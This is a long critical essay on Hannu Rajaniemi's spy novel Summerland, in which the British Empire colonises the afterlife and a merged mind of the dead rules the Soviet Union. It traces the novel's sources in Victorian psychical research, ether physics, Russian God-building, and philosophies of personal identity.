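# Hannu Rajaniemi's novel Summerland (2018): life after death and a ruling mind made from the dead

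## The novel, its plot and where its ideas came from

*Summerland* is a 2018 spy novel by the Finnish-born writer Hannu Rajaniemi. It takes place in 1938, in a world where the British Empire has colonised the afterlife and a mind made of merged dead souls governs the Soviet Union. The plot is a hunt for a double agent. The two states also offer rival ways of surviving death, and most of the main characters end up wanting neither. What follows gives away the ending.

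Rajaniemi earned a doctorate in string theory at the University of Edinburgh and later co-founded HelixNano, a synthetic biology company. Before *Summerland* he was known for the Jean le Flambeur trilogy (*The Quantum Thief*, *The Fractal Prince* and *The Causal Angel*, 2010 to 2014). It follows a thief through a distant future where AIs and "godlike entities" run the solar system, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Rajaniemi, Hannu*.

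Gollancz published *Summerland* in Britain and Tor published it in the United States in June 2018, according to *KEN MACLEOD QUOTE FOR SUMMERLAND BY HANNU RAJANIEMI* (2018), a notice from Rajaniemi's agent, John Jarrold. The first chapter had already appeared in two 2017 books, a Gollancz paperback of Rajaniemi's stories and an anthology of Finnish fiction. Author Wars' *Summerland* entry lists both. ActuSF published a French edition in July 2022, and a Gallimard paperback followed in 2024.

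### A different 1938

The novel's history diverges from ours around 1900. Jack Deighton's review places the break at radio experiments that reached the world of the dead. In Jason Sheehan's summary for MPR News (2018), the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi tunes a wireless to strange frequencies, hears ghosts and shares the invention with the British, from whom the Soviets steal it. A British colonel then leads an expedition into the afterlife. According to Ellis's *Le Carre In The Underworld*, the colonel has help from Marconi and a thinly disguised H. G. Wells, and draws on the theories of Charles Howard Hinton, a real mathematician who wrote about the fourth dimension.

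Listening to the dead soon becomes a schoolboy's hobby. Ellis quotes a passage in which Peter Bloom, the future double agent, is ten years old. His nanny has found the crystal set under his bed, and his mother wants to know what the dead say to him. He explains that the basic kit can only receive, that there is a lot of static, and that "mostly you only get the recent dead." He has read up on the subject in a book called *Powell's Aetheric Mechanics for Boys*.

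The discovery also has military uses. Germany loses the First World War to "ectotechnology", including ectotanks and aetherguns (Wolfe, 2018, *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Summerland by Hannu Rajaniemi*). Souls power such weapons, according to Shelf Awareness' *Summerland* (2018). This energy also harmed the people who wielded it. Matt Hilliard, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, describes the heroine's husband as a psychological wreck because of it.

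In the novel's 1938, Britain and the Soviet Union are the main antagonists in a cold war that has begun about ten years early and may turn hot in Spain. Deighton points out that there is no Nazi threat. In our history Britain officially stayed out of the Spanish Civil War, but in the novel, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Summerland*, it supports the Fascists while the Soviet Union assists the Communists. Stalin is also in Spain, as a dissident trying to seize power there, and Deighton notes that he goes by his original surname, Dzhugashvili. Presumably he never took power at home, where Lenin's ghost is the core of the Presence, the merged mind that rules the Soviet Union.

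Other historical figures appear in altered roles. Queen Victoria still reigns, from the afterlife. The Pope is called Teilhard and preaches a vision of universal evolution, which Wolfe connects to the French thinker of that name. The prime minister, Herbert Blanco West, is H. G. Wells under another name, a former draper's apprentice who once dreamed of Martian invasions and invisible men. Kirkus Reviews also sees some David Lloyd George in him. Ellis notes that "Blanco" and "West" are names that belonged to Wells's illegitimate children. The joke bears on the plot, because Peter Bloom turns out to be West's illegitimate son.

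### The defector and the mole

In the novel, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) is divided into the Winter Court, staffed by the living, and the Summer Court, staffed by the dead and named after Summerland, the British-held part of the afterlife. The dead have advantages as spies because they cross great distances quickly and can see emotions in a living brain, which makes them hard to lie to. But they barely perceive the physical world and need special devices to act on it. They speak to the living through an "ectophone" and must hire a medium's body to walk among them.

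Rachel White belongs to the Winter Court and has spent twenty years in the service. At the start of the book she is looking after a Soviet defector who seems bent on getting himself killed. Wolfe recounts that she saves him from a pointless duel, but he then shoots himself while she is questioning him. Ellis adds that the defector courts death without a Ticket, the memorised figure that admits a soul to Summerland's capital and keeps it from fading. Before he dies, he tells her that he has been running an agent inside the Summer Court, a dead British officer named Peter Bloom.

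Rachel reports this and nobody acts on it. Reviewers give two compatible explanations. The first is that she is a woman. Her superior is so sure the defector has duped her that he moves her to the finance section, and Deighton writes that the service considers a woman the obvious target for anyone who wants to sow distrust. Sheehan mentions the inevitable charge of hysteria. The second is Bloom's family. Kirkus Reviews describes him as closely connected to the prime minister, so no one will "risk career and afterlife" to investigate him. In the novel, Bloom is the prime minister's illegitimate son. Hilliard says only that the man Bloom grew up with may not be his biological father, and that his mother died without revealing the secret.

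In an ordinary spy novel, an officer who accuses the wrong man can lose a job, a pension or perhaps a life. In Summerland, the state also decides who gets a Ticket, so it can threaten its officers with the loss of their afterlife as well. Rachel goes after Bloom anyway, in secret and on her own.

Rajaniemi alternates between Rachel's point of view and Bloom's, which Deighton thinks is unusual for the genre, so the reader always knows that Rachel is right. The open questions are whether she can prove it and why Bloom would betray Britain when it has already given him a life after death. In Hilliard's reading, Bloom finds the British afterlife repellent because it robs life on earth of meaning. He hopes to join the Presence instead. His treason is therefore at least as much metaphysical as political, and the mole hunt becomes an argument about what should happen to people when they die.

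### "Ectopunk"

Rajaniemi described the still untitled book in a 2014 interview with the science fiction trade magazine Locus, four years before it came out. He said he had a contract with Gollancz for three unconnected novels and that the first would be an alternate history. He called the genre "ectopunk", from ectoplasm and steampunk, though he added that it was not really steampunk.

The history of science had caught Rajaniemi's interest. He told Locus that spiritualism "wasn't just this pseudo-religious movement". It was part of the thinking of nineteenth-century scientists and became entangled with Darwin's theory of evolution, and mathematicians began to speculate about the fourth dimension, the ether and the afterlife. The novel uses nearly all of these ideas. In the endorsement that John Jarrold published, the Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod summed up the premise by asking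 what if the great scientists who fell for psychical research had been right.

In the interview, Rajaniemi also mentions two writers who bear on the book, Wells and Olaf Stapledon. He read Wells before he read Isaac Asimov, and Stapledon's *Last and First Men* "left a huge impression" on him as a boy. He had recently reread Stapledon's *Star Maker* and been "completely blown away" by it. He said that one can think of the universe itself as a character in that novel. He does not tie either writer to the new project, but his enthusiasm for *Star Maker* makes the vast composite mind in his next novel less surprising.

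Wolfe explains the spy plot by saying that Rajaniemi likes to combine a strange world with a familiar plot. The trilogy borrowed the master-thief tale from Maurice Leblanc's Arsène Lupin stories, and *Summerland* borrows the classic British spy story, complete with double agents, class tensions and short-sighted bureaucrats. I think the plot itself suggests a better reason, which is that when two states have incompatible afterlives, a double agent can betray something much larger than a country.

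Jane Archer, a real British intelligence officer, was a model for the novel's heroine, Rachel. Kim Philby, the most notorious of the Soviet agents inside SIS, sidelined Archer. He has a minor part in the novel, as do Guy Burgess and Anthony Blunt, two other Britons who spied for Moscow. Rachel's career, though, suffers because of a superior who is merely foolish and prejudiced rather than a Soviet agent, which makes the institution look worse.

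### John Gray's two quests

A key influence on the novel was *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), a history by the English political philosopher John Gray. Gray argues that Darwin had left people facing "final oblivion when they died and eventual extinction as a species", and that two groups who could not bear this, one British and one Russian, turned to science for a way out. The novel's two powers closely match these groups.

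The British group was made up of eminent late Victorians and Edwardians, including the former prime minister Arthur Balfour and the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. They wanted evidence that the individual personality survives death. *Our obsession with immortality* (Sheather, 2011) describes their main method. The poet F. W. H. Myers and the psychologist William James agreed that whichever of them died first would send the other a message. After Myers died, a series of women produced thousands of pages of "automatic writing", which they believed he was dictating to them. According to *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (Tenner, 2011), Gray thinks the texts merely projected the philosophy and culture that the living writers shared.

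Sidgwick feared that without a benevolent God morality was only a shifting set of convenient rules, and he looked to the afterlife for reassurance, according to White in *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray*. The séances did not provide it. One message that supposedly came from Sidgwick after his death said that "we no more solve the riddle of death by dying" than we solve life by being born. In *Summerland*, everything these people hoped to prove is true, but for Peter Bloom a guaranteed afterlife empties life of meaning.

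In the circle's oddest project, a man and a woman of the group, each married to someone else, conceived a child who members believed had been designed by the dead to save humanity from chaos. The child, Henry Coombe-Tennant, became a Guards officer, a spy and finally a Catholic monk. According to Theos' *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray* (2011), nobody seems to have told him of his destiny, while Tenner writes that he learned something of his origin near the end of his life. Coombe-Tennant, an illegitimate son of the governing class who went into intelligence work ignorant of his parentage, closely resembles Peter Bloom. The resemblance is considerable but only circumstantial evidence that Rajaniemi drew on his life.

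Gray's Russians were the God-builders, early twentieth-century Marxists who wanted collective humanity to take the place of God. They included the novelist Maxim Gorky and Anatoly Lunacharsky, later the Soviet commissar for education and culture. They wanted to defeat death by remaking the human being, not to contact the dead. Some drew on the mystic Nikolai Fedorov, who had proposed to rebuild the bodies of everyone who had ever died and send them out to colonise space. When Lenin died in 1924, the revolutionary Leonid Krasin set up a commission to plan his mausoleum, which Tenner describes as partly a laboratory for preserving Lenin until science could revive him. Gray's book takes its title from this commission.

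In the novel Lenin needs no embalming, because his ghost is at work. Rajaniemi makes him the god, which is ironic because Lenin and Stalin both scoffed at the God-builders, as Jones (2011) notes in an interview with Gray in *Human Quest For Immortality*.

Reviewers of Gray's book doubted that its halves belonged together. Sheather thought the leap from English drawing rooms to Bolshevik Russia might be too long, and White could not see what a catalogue of Soviet crimes had to do with survival after death. The Independent's review of *The Immortalization Commission* connects the halves through H. G. Wells, the utopian who had an affair with a woman from Gorky's household. The connection is weak as history but works rather well in Rajaniemi's novel, which puts a version of Wells in Downing Street, makes both quests succeed, and sets the results against each other in a single war.

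Gray sides with neither group. "We could be friendlier to our mortality", he told Jones, since our lives are valuable partly because they are short. The characters in *Summerland* who turn down both afterlives come close to this position, but they also hope that a faded soul goes somewhere better, which Gray does not suggest.

### The Long Now talk

Rajaniemi gave a talk on the historical material on 10 July 2018, two weeks after the American publication, at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking. *The Spirit Singularity* (Rajaniemi, 2018), the announcement of the talk, lists spirit-powered sewing machines, "aetheric knots" and the four-dimensional geometry of Lenin's tomb among its topics. It also raises the question of what we can learn from these Victorian obsessions about the present fascination with intelligent machines and immortality.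 A video of the talk runs to 64 minutes, and a shorter clip is titled *Science and the Spirit Child*, which suggests that the talk covered the Coombe-Tennant affair.

The question has two parts because it draws on two modern ideas, mind uploading and collective superintelligence. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Britain's afterlife resembles this because individual people continue to exist in a new form. Gray ends his book with the advocates of uploading, especially the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and treats them as heirs of the psychical researchers and the God-builders. Collective superintelligence is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any individual human mind. The Presence resembles such a system, and Hilliard calls it a "transhuman superintelligence", one that the Soviets built to solve the problem of central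 planning.

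## Britain's afterlife: how a single mind is kept going after death

In *Summerland*, Britons prepare for the afterlife by memorising a Ticket, which Kirkus Reviews calls "a kind of four-dimensional hieroglyph". They visualise it when they die, and how they die hardly matters. Sheehan mentions machinery that helps people across but notes that a gun or a large rock also works. According to Ellis, a soul without a Ticket fades after a day instead of settling in the Summer City.

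Reviewers disagree about who built this city. Kirkus Reviews credits a vanished alien race, Sheehan wonders about aliens or "an ancient race of powerful ghosts", and Ellis writes as if the British had built it. These accounts are compatible if the British moved into an abandoned city and remodelled it, which is roughly how kieralesley, a reader on StoryGraph, describes it. The alien structures lose their shape when nobody maintains them. British architects, or "aethertects", have created districts there that look like the better parts of London.

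A dead person's memories travel in a soul-stone called the luz, which preserves the mind. The word comes from Jewish legend, in which the luz is a small, indestructible bone in the spine from which God will rebuild the body at the resurrection. In one old story, a rabbi lays the bone on an anvil and strikes it with a hammer, and the anvil splits.

Even with a Ticket and a stone, the dead need a steady supply of vim, the spiritual energy that holds them together. They have to earn it, and it is also their money, so buying anything in the Summer City uses up a little of what keeps them in existence. A ghost who runs out, "through either poverty or accident" in Hilliard's words, fades like a soul that never had a Ticket.

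### What the dead can see

The dead can see nothing of the material world except "electricity and the soul-sparks of the living", according to a line of the novel that Wolfe quotes. A dead spy can therefore watch fear in an officer's brain from close by but presumably cannot read the letter on the officer's desk. Over time the dead develop "hypersight", which lets them perceive directions that the living cannot. They travel by thought and can store memories outside their minds.

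To handle the letter, the spy would have to hire a medium, who can host a dead person only briefly. Physical presence is a luxury after death, since only the wealthy can rent living bodies, according to *The Dead Spy on the Living in the Supernatural Espionage Thriller Summerland*, a Barnes & Noble review.

### Ether and the fourth dimension

The scientific speculation Rajaniemi described to Locus was often quite technical. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested that atoms were tiny whirling rings in the ether, the invisible fluid that physicists then believed filled all space and carried light. In a fluid without friction, such a ring would never break up. Thomson got the idea partly from watching his friend Peter Guthrie Tait make smoke rings in Edinburgh. If solid matter was only a pattern in the ether, the ether might also contain other patterns that nobody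 could see.

Tait and the physicist Balfour Stewart based a theory of the afterlife on this possibility in *The Unseen Universe* (1875). They began with the discovery that the visible universe is steadily losing its useful energy, and supposed that this energy passes into a second, unseen universe connected to ours. Every thought moves molecules in the brain, and some of this motion remains there as ordinary memory. They proposed that the rest passes into an invisible body and leaves a second record, which the person can still use after the brain dies. Stewart and Tait had announced the theory in the journal *Nature* a year earlier as an anagram, whose solution ended "may explain a future state".

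The luz stone serves as that second record. The theory may also explain why the novel's dead can see electricity but little else. James Clerk Maxwell, another physicist in this circle, had explained electricity and magnetism as conditions of the ether, so a creature living in the ether might well sense them directly.

The physics of Rajaniemi's afterlife comes partly from men who would have been embarrassed by it. Maxwell kept his distance from Tait's afterlife. In his *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on the ether, he wrote that whether it could form the bodies of thinking beings was "a question far transcending the limits of physical speculation". He also wrote a comic poem on the subject, with the line "My soul is an entangled knot". Thomson called spiritualism a "wretched superstition".

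Charles Howard Hinton, whose theories guide the novel's expedition into the afterlife, was much less cautious. A later edition of his essay *What Is the Fourth Dimension?* (1880) carried the subtitle *Ghosts Explained*. Hinton reasons by analogy from imaginary creatures that live in a plane and know nothing of up or down. If someone lifted an object off their plane, it would vanish from their view. A being that could move in a fourth dimension would appear and disappear in our space in the same way.

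The analogy also explains how such a being could see inside closed things. If a coin lies on a table with a square drawn around it, a flat creature on the tabletop outside the square cannot see the coin, because the sides block its view from every direction. A person looking down from above can see the coin, because the square has no height and so nothing blocks the view from that direction.

The same thing works one dimension up. If every point has four coordinates (x, y, z, w), our space can be the points where w = 0. Suppose a coin is at (0, 0, 0, 0), in the middle of a locked safe whose six walls also lie at w = 0. An observer at (0, 0, 0, 1) looks at the coin along the line (0, 0, 0, w), with w falling from 1 to 0. That line enters our space only at the coin, so it never crosses a wall. The observer can look into a living brain inside a skull in the same way.

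If only geometry mattered, the observer would see the bone as well. The dead in the novel don't see it because they see very little matter of any kind, and the ether explains this limit better than the fourth dimension does.

The Ticket probably also derives from Hinton's work. In *A New Era of Thought* (1888), he told readers to memorise a set of coloured cubes until they could picture the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Hinton hoped the exercise would enlarge the mind, while in the novel memorising a four-dimensional figure allows people to go on existing after death.

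### The case for the Summer City

Britain's dead survive in the sense most people would mean. They arrive in the Summer City remembering their lives and still caring about the people in them. Rachel White sometimes talks to her dead mother over a kind of telephone. Bloom works for the same service as living officers. Many of the dead keep their old line of work and commute to the office by subway, according to SFcrowsnest's *Summerland by Hannu Rajaniemi (book review)*. They are still prudish about dress, though their clothes exist only in their minds.

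Goldschlager (2019), in *Amy Goldschlager Reviews Summerland Audiobook by Hannu Rajaniemi*, could not understand why anyone would want to go to the Summer City, with its commuting and extra paperwork, and thought oblivion seemed preferable. A defender of the city could answer that few living commuters would rather not exist, and that the tedium is a sign that the same person has survived, since someone still doing the same job should still find some of it boring.

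The dead characters seem to have kept their appetite for life. Sheehan found that they "want more, want harder, struggle more fiercely" than the living ones, and Kirkus Reviews found them more substantial.

Goldschlager's complaint about vim is harder to answer. She describes the dead as making a "continual, desperate effort" to earn enough of it to hold together. A living worker can hope to retire, but a ghost in the Summer City who stops earning will eventually fade unless it has savings or somebody else pays, so those with the most vim can last longest. Hilliard therefore thinks of the place as a second life more than an afterlife, one that still ends in something much like death.

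### The clerk who lost her face

Money may not be enough, however. Hilliard quotes a scene in which Bloom visits a clerk in an archive of the dead. When he joined the Summer Court, she was pretty, with auburn hair. She still wears the same white blouses and short skirts, but her hair has lost its colour and her face is "a translucent oval", lit from inside by her luz stone. To manipulate her feelings, Bloom kisses her where her mouth used to be, and her skin feels like a soap bubble.

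John Locke argues in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that a person today is the same as a person in the past if today's consciousness reaches back, through memory, to what the earlier person did and thought. The clerk's stone is still glowing, and if it still gives her the memories of the auburn-haired woman, Locke would count her as the same person. She can evidently do her job, and Bloom's plan assumes that she still has feelings he can work on.

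But her face should not have worn away unless something else had too. The dead have no flesh, and if their bodies work the way their clothes do, they look the way they think of themselves. On that reading, the clerk has lost her face because she no longer pictures herself as having one. This would be a change in her mind that Locke's test could miss, since a person can remember an old life perfectly and no longer feel that it matters. Hilliard concludes that ghosts in general become less human the longer they stay.

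The change is also fairly quick, since it has happened within Bloom's own time at the Court. Vim does not seem to prevent it, because the clerk would have faded without enough vim. The Barnes & Noble review mentions very old spirits who are "no longer recognizably human" and haunt the more recent dead, and they may show what she is becoming. Britain can keep a soul going for a long time, but it promised people that they themselves would go on, and her change makes that promise look much weaker.

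### Who gets in, and who never leaves

Accounts of who qualifies for a Ticket vary. Ellis limits Tickets to "British subjects of a certain status", and kieralesley calls the system "vaguely meritocratic". Hilliard compares it to a heaven for the good, in which being good means being a good citizen of the state. All three could be true at once, because the government has to decide what counts as merit, and a class-bound empire will probably define it in ways that favour its own upper ranks. According to the Barnes & Noble review, the class system continues largely unchanged after death.

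Reviewers do not explain how Britain keeps the Ticket scarce. A Ticket is a figure that one person can memorise and could usually pass on, so either each Ticket works for only one soul or the state guards the figures closely. Vim would give the authorities a second means of control, since an intruder would still have to earn it. Hilliard found no answer in the book to how scarce vim is or who allocates it.

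Those already in the Summer City have little reason to make room for anyone else. Queen Victoria gives orders from a palace there, according to Robin Rendle's review on his website. She came to the throne in 1837, well before the novel's history departs from ours, so by 1938 she has reigned for 101 years. Dead businessmen also still run their companies.

In our history, even rulers whom nobody could remove have eventually died, and their deaths have let heirs and junior partners take over, usually without a fight. In Summerland, a living person who dislikes the people in charge cannot count on death to remove them, and may one day need a Ticket from the state they head. Hilliard calls the city "a force for societal stasis" and asks whether the dead vote, another question the novel leaves open. SFcrowsnest observes that the social consequences hardly affect the plot.

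The clerk makes the Queen's position more worrying. If the dead slowly become less human, the longest-serving rulers have changed the most. An empire that wanted continuity could end up with a sovereign who keeps her memories and title but no longer has much in common with her living subjects.

### Is it uploading?

Wolfe reads all this machinery as information technology in a 1930s form. Rachel's ectophone looks like ordinary equipment of the time, but it connects her to a dead clerk who travels by thought to the "aetheric stacks" and looks things up, which Wolfe calls a ghostly version of data-mining. He likens hypersight to augmented reality and the aethertects' city to a virtual world. Kirkus Reviews also noticed that most computer functions have an "ecto-equivalent", and Hilliard thinks the rules of the afterlife owe more to cyberpunk than to spiritualism.

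Wolfe compares the soul-stones to the "gogols" of the Jean le Flambeur trilogy, which are uploaded human minds that their owners can copy and put to work as software. The name recalls Nikolai Gogol's novel *Dead Souls*, in which a swindler buys up dead serfs who still count as property on paper. SFcrowsnest similarly compares the dead who carry on with their business to characters in other science fiction who upload themselves "to a virtual existence".

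The reading is persuasive as far as memory goes. Stewart and Tait had already imagined that a mind keeps a second record of itself outside the brain, much like a computer backup, so Rajaniemi had a Victorian precedent for the idea.

The afterlife's likeness to mind uploading does not extend to copying. A computer that held a complete record of Peter Bloom could run two Blooms, or a thousand. Each would remember being the original, but they could not all be the same man. If the scan left the living Bloom unharmed, he would have good reason to doubt that the copy's survival was his own. Sheehan describes death in *Summerland* as "a transition between states", and the other reviewers also write of a single soul that leaves the body and goes somewhere else. Nobody in the novel meets a duplicate, and the Summer Court cannot staff an office with copies of its best officer or restore Bloom from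 a copy if he fades.

This spares the British dead the usual worry about uploading, that the person dies and only a replica wakes up. Their trouble starts later, with the slow changes that the clerk has undergone. The same arrangement also makes it rather disturbing that the afterlife's buildings, according to the Barnes & Noble review, consist of abandoned soul-stones. If those stones once held memories as the luz does, a stone can outlast its owner, and the British dead may be living and working inside the remains of earlier dead.

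## The Soviet Presence: a ruling mind made by merging the dead

The Soviets merge their dead into the Presence. Hilliard describes newly dead Russians continuously joining what was originally Lenin's ghost. Kirkus Reviews says the Presence contains millions of souls and rules "with uncanny precision". Shelf Awareness calls it a "manmade god".

### Why a planner would want the dead

The Soviets built the Presence to solve the problem of running a planned economy, in which officials, not markets, decide how much of everything to make. The calculations are awkward even for two goods. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To deliver 95 tonnes of steel, the planners must order 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, because mining the coal uses up the other five tonnes of steel. With a thousand products, there are a million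 possible figures for how much of one goes into another.

Faster arithmetic would help with this, but the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that getting the figures is harder than doing the sums. Millions of people each know something about a particular machine or warehouse, and they could hardly write it all down. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and users everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

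A merged mind could absorb people along with what they know. A foreman who could never explain in a report why one furnace needs an extra hour would still bring that knowledge into the merged mind after death. The knowledge would become outdated as the furnace wore out, which is presumably why the merging has to be continuous. Even then, the Presence would know least about new factories and young workers. It would still need reports from the living, because the novel's dead barely perceive matter.

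Real Soviet planners struggled to get accurate reports from factories. A manager who admitted to spare capacity could expect a higher target the next year, so managers hid it. If the Presence can see emotions as the novel's other dead do, lying to it would be much riskier than lying to an ordinary planning office.

### Who is in it, and who is in charge

Reviewers disagree about which of the dead join the Presence. According to Boing Boing's review, it absorbs "the nation's best thinkers" and becomes capable of "incredible leaps of reasoning". The Barnes & Noble review describes it as absorbing "the worthy dead", and Hilliard writes simply of newly dead Russians. A mind made only from dead geniuses would reason well but lack what a foreman knows about his furnace, so a state that wanted to solve the planning problem would need ordinary workers too.

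A Presence of "millions" could still exclude many of the dead. In our history, at least three million Soviet citizens died in a typical year of this period. Merging all of them from Lenin's death in 1924 onward would have brought the Presence to more than forty million souls by 1938. Most of the accounts would fit a state that merged many of its dead but applied some test of worth, though none of them describes such a test.

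The accounts also disagree about Lenin. Goldschlager describes a supercomputer based on a hive mind of the dead and controlled by Lenin's spirit, which would make the other souls his tools. Rendle identifies the Presence with Lenin's spirit and writes that it has "consumed" the others. Kirkus and Barnes & Noble describe Lenin as the core of a single merged mind. Hilliard agrees, and his remark that the Presence was originally Lenin's ghost suggests that it has since become something else. One merged mind is therefore the better-supported reading. A newspaper headline that Sheehan quotes from the end of the novel still calls the Soviet ruler "Lenin's ghost", but a newspaper might use the name out of habit.

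Wolfe claims that most of the dead in Summerland hope eventually to join the Presence. No other reviewer supports this, and it fits the plot badly. The Presence rules Britain's chief enemy, so if most of the Summer City wanted to join it, Peter Bloom's secret wish to do so would be ordinary. Wolfe may have attributed Bloom's hope to the whole city.

### The God-builders

Some Russian Marxists really did want people to merge into something like a god. In *Religion and Socialism* (1908), Anatoly Lunacharsky wrote that humanity had to "almost organically merge into an integral unity". He meant a "psychic, consciously emotional linking-together" of living people, which he considered a religious emotion. *God-Building as a Work of Art* (Vidokle and Emmelhainz, 2020) quotes the passage and traces the idea to the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach's "religion of humanity".

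Maxim Gorky put a similar idea into a novella, *The Confession*, the same year. At its climax, the combined will of a crowd makes a paralysed girl walk. Alexander Bogdanov, a physician in the same circle, avoided the religious language. His novel *Red Star*, also published in 1908, describes a communist society on Mars where people exchange blood to prolong their lives. Its planners publish figures showing which industries are short of labour, and workers volunteer to fill the gaps. Bogdanov later tried the transfusions on himself and died in 1928 after exchanging blood with a student who had malaria.

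The Presence does the same job as Bogdanov's Martian statisticians, but his Martians keep their own minds and can ignore the figures. The God-builders wanted to deify humanity as a whole, with no single leader at the centre. Lenin wrote to Gorky in 1913 that god-seeking differed from god-building no more than a yellow devil differs from a blue one.

Nikolai Fedorov, who influenced some of this circle, would probably have objected to the Presence for another reason. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) explain in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* that he saw raising the dead as "the common task", a duty the living owed them and had to carry out by material means. With the famines of the late nineteenth century in mind, he attacked the idea of progress because it lets each generation prosper at the expense of earlier ones. "Progress is true hell", he wrote. The Presence puts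 the dead to work for a living state and returns nobody to life, so it is closer to what Fedorov condemned than to what he proposed.

Fedorov's influence on the Bolsheviks is easy to exaggerate. He was a Moscow librarian who talked for hours with visitors such as Leo Tolstoy and the future rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. But according to *No Man's Space* (Simakova, 2016), his disciples began assembling his theoretical works only in 1906, three years after his death, and these works, which contradicted official atheism, were not published in Soviet times. The state also shot or sent to camps several religious thinkers he had influenced.

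### Lenin's body and Malevich's cube

Leonid Krasin, an engineer, told mourners at a comrade's funeral that science would one day resurrect "great historical figures". After Lenin died, Krasin tried to preserve the body by refrigeration. The skin began to discolour, and a team under the anatomist Vladimir Vorobiev and the biochemist Boris Zbarsky took over, using chemicals instead.

The evidence for an official Soviet plan to revive Lenin, as in the story that Tenner takes from Gray, is poor. Krasin's belief in resurrection is well documented, but the story of a laboratory waiting to bring Lenin back is mostly legend. The leadership at first intended to bury Lenin after forty days, and seems to have decided only gradually to keep the body permanently. Doctors had removed the brain and the main organs, which would be strange if anyone expected to revive him. The historian Nina Tumarkin, in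 *Lenin Lives!* (1983), does connect the embalming with God-building, but the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak has shown that the embalmers cared more about Lenin's outward form than about keeping the original flesh.

In a 1924 text, the painter Kazimir Malevich proposed the cube as a symbol of Lenin's eternal life and wanted every Leninist to keep one at home. Alexei Shchusev, the architect of Lenin's mausoleum, also considered the cube eternal and based his design on it. Malevich had used "fourth dimension" in the titles of paintings in 1915, when the writer P. D. Ouspensky was popularising Hinton's theories in Russia.

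These facts suggest a four-dimensional tomb. If a tesseract crosses our space parallel to one of its faces, we see only a cube. A cubical tomb could therefore be the visible slice of a larger one, and its occupant could leave in the fourth direction without opening a door. Rajaniemi presumably had something like this in mind when he put the geometry of Lenin's tomb on the programme of his Long Now talk. This is an interpretation of Malevich's symbolism, and the actual mausoleum on Red Square is an ordinary building.

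Vidokle, an artist who makes films about Fedorov and his followers, goes further. He says that Malevich's *Architectons*, sculptural models from the 1920s, were designs for space stations that would keep the dead frozen until their resurrection. Vidokle quotes a passage in which Malevich writes about building a satellite between the earth and the moon, but the passage does not mention the dead, and Vidokle gives no other evidence that the *Architectons* were meant to house them.

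### Why Bloom wants to join

Bloom is the best advocate for the Presence because he already has a secure afterlife and still wants to give it up for the Presence. His complaint about lost meaning is easy to follow. If a man knows that he will return to his job after he dies, little that he does while alive is urgent, and the Summer City only gives him more time to do the same work.

The Presence can offer Bloom a proper ending. His separate life would stop, but a mind far more capable than his own would go on using what he had learned. He would also escape the slow decline of the clerk whose face has worn away, who is losing herself without benefit to anyone.

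According to Fantasy Literature, a series of flashbacks to Bloom's time at Cambridge shows how the Soviets turned him. The university is an obvious choice, since Philby, Burgess and Blunt all studied there. In our history, the rise of fascism did much to push such men towards Moscow. The novel has no Nazi Germany. Britain's support for the Fascists in Spain preserves some of this motive, but Rajaniemi needs another reason for a clever young Englishman to change sides, and he uses disgust with the afterlife.

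Bloom's handlers have promised him the merger as a reward, but Fantasy Literature reports that he comes to have second thoughts. He has good reason to, because he may not exist afterward to enjoy it, and because the Soviets would presumably gain everything he knows about the Summer Court.

### What would be left of him

The Presence might well remember being a boy with a crystal set under his bed. By Locke's memory test, it would then be Bloom. But it would also remember leading the October Revolution, so it would be Lenin too. If Bloom and Lenin are each the same person as the Presence, then Bloom and Lenin must be the same person, which is absurd. Shared memories therefore cannot be enough for Bloom to survive the merger.

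The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that survival could be a matter of degree. In *Personal Identity* (1971), he imagined two people fusing into one. He suggested that their compatible desires could exist side by side, while equal and opposite desires would cancel out. If one desire was stronger than its opposite, it would remain but become weaker. A fusion of two people could therefore preserve much of both.

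In a mind with ten million equal members, Bloom would contribute one ten-millionth of the desires. His view on any question would make no noticeable difference, whether or not most of the others agreed with him. His memories might survive in full, but he would have almost no say in what the Presence did with them.

Bloom could reply that he only wanted his life to count for something, not to survive in Locke's sense. This is a coherent wish, and probably the best defence of the merger. But it makes the value of joining depend on what the Presence does, and, as Hilliard notes, the novel shows little of the Presence.

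### Aims, correction and leaving

It is unclear whose aims the Presence serves. If Lenin controls the other souls, the Soviet Union has a ruler who cannot die, much as Britain has Queen Victoria. If all the souls have equal influence, the Presence's aims should change as more people die and join it, but only slowly. Three million souls joining forty million would make up about 7 per cent of the total. The merged mind might also want things that none of its members wanted when they were alive.

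The "uncanny precision" that Kirkus mentions doesn't show that the Presence governs well, because a government can carry out a bad plan precisely. In a market, people who dislike a factory's shoes can refuse to buy them, and its managers will eventually notice. A mind that remembers wearing millions of pairs of shoes may see no reason to ask people what they want. Citizens who complained would be arguing with a ruler that knew far more than they did and might include their own grandparents. Stalin, the most prominent opponent of the Presence, is fighting it from Spain. In Rendle's account he wants to destroy it, which suggests that he has given up on reforming it.

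Reviewers do not mention anyone leaving the Presence, either. Someone might be able to separate a merged soul if it keeps its own luz stone, with its memories inside, but there may be nothing left to separate if the Presence has pooled the memories. Bloom would then have to act on his doubts before he joined. Afterwards, the Presence might report that he was content, but his old colleagues could not ask Bloom himself whether that was true.

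## The case for refusing both afterlives, and the critics' verdicts

Late in the novel, Britain and the Soviet Union turn out to have a common enemy in the Cullers, entities in the afterlife that pounce on any activity they detect there and make the inhabitants fade. Deighton describes them and complains that Rajaniemi makes little of them. Hilliard writes of "an ancient demonic force" that endangers everyone in the afterlife, and says the book suddenly turns from spy story to epic fantasy. Mark Yon, reviewing the book on StoryGraph, thought the last part "rather Lovecraft-ian", a reference to H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer whose characters often discover ancient beings that could wipe them out.

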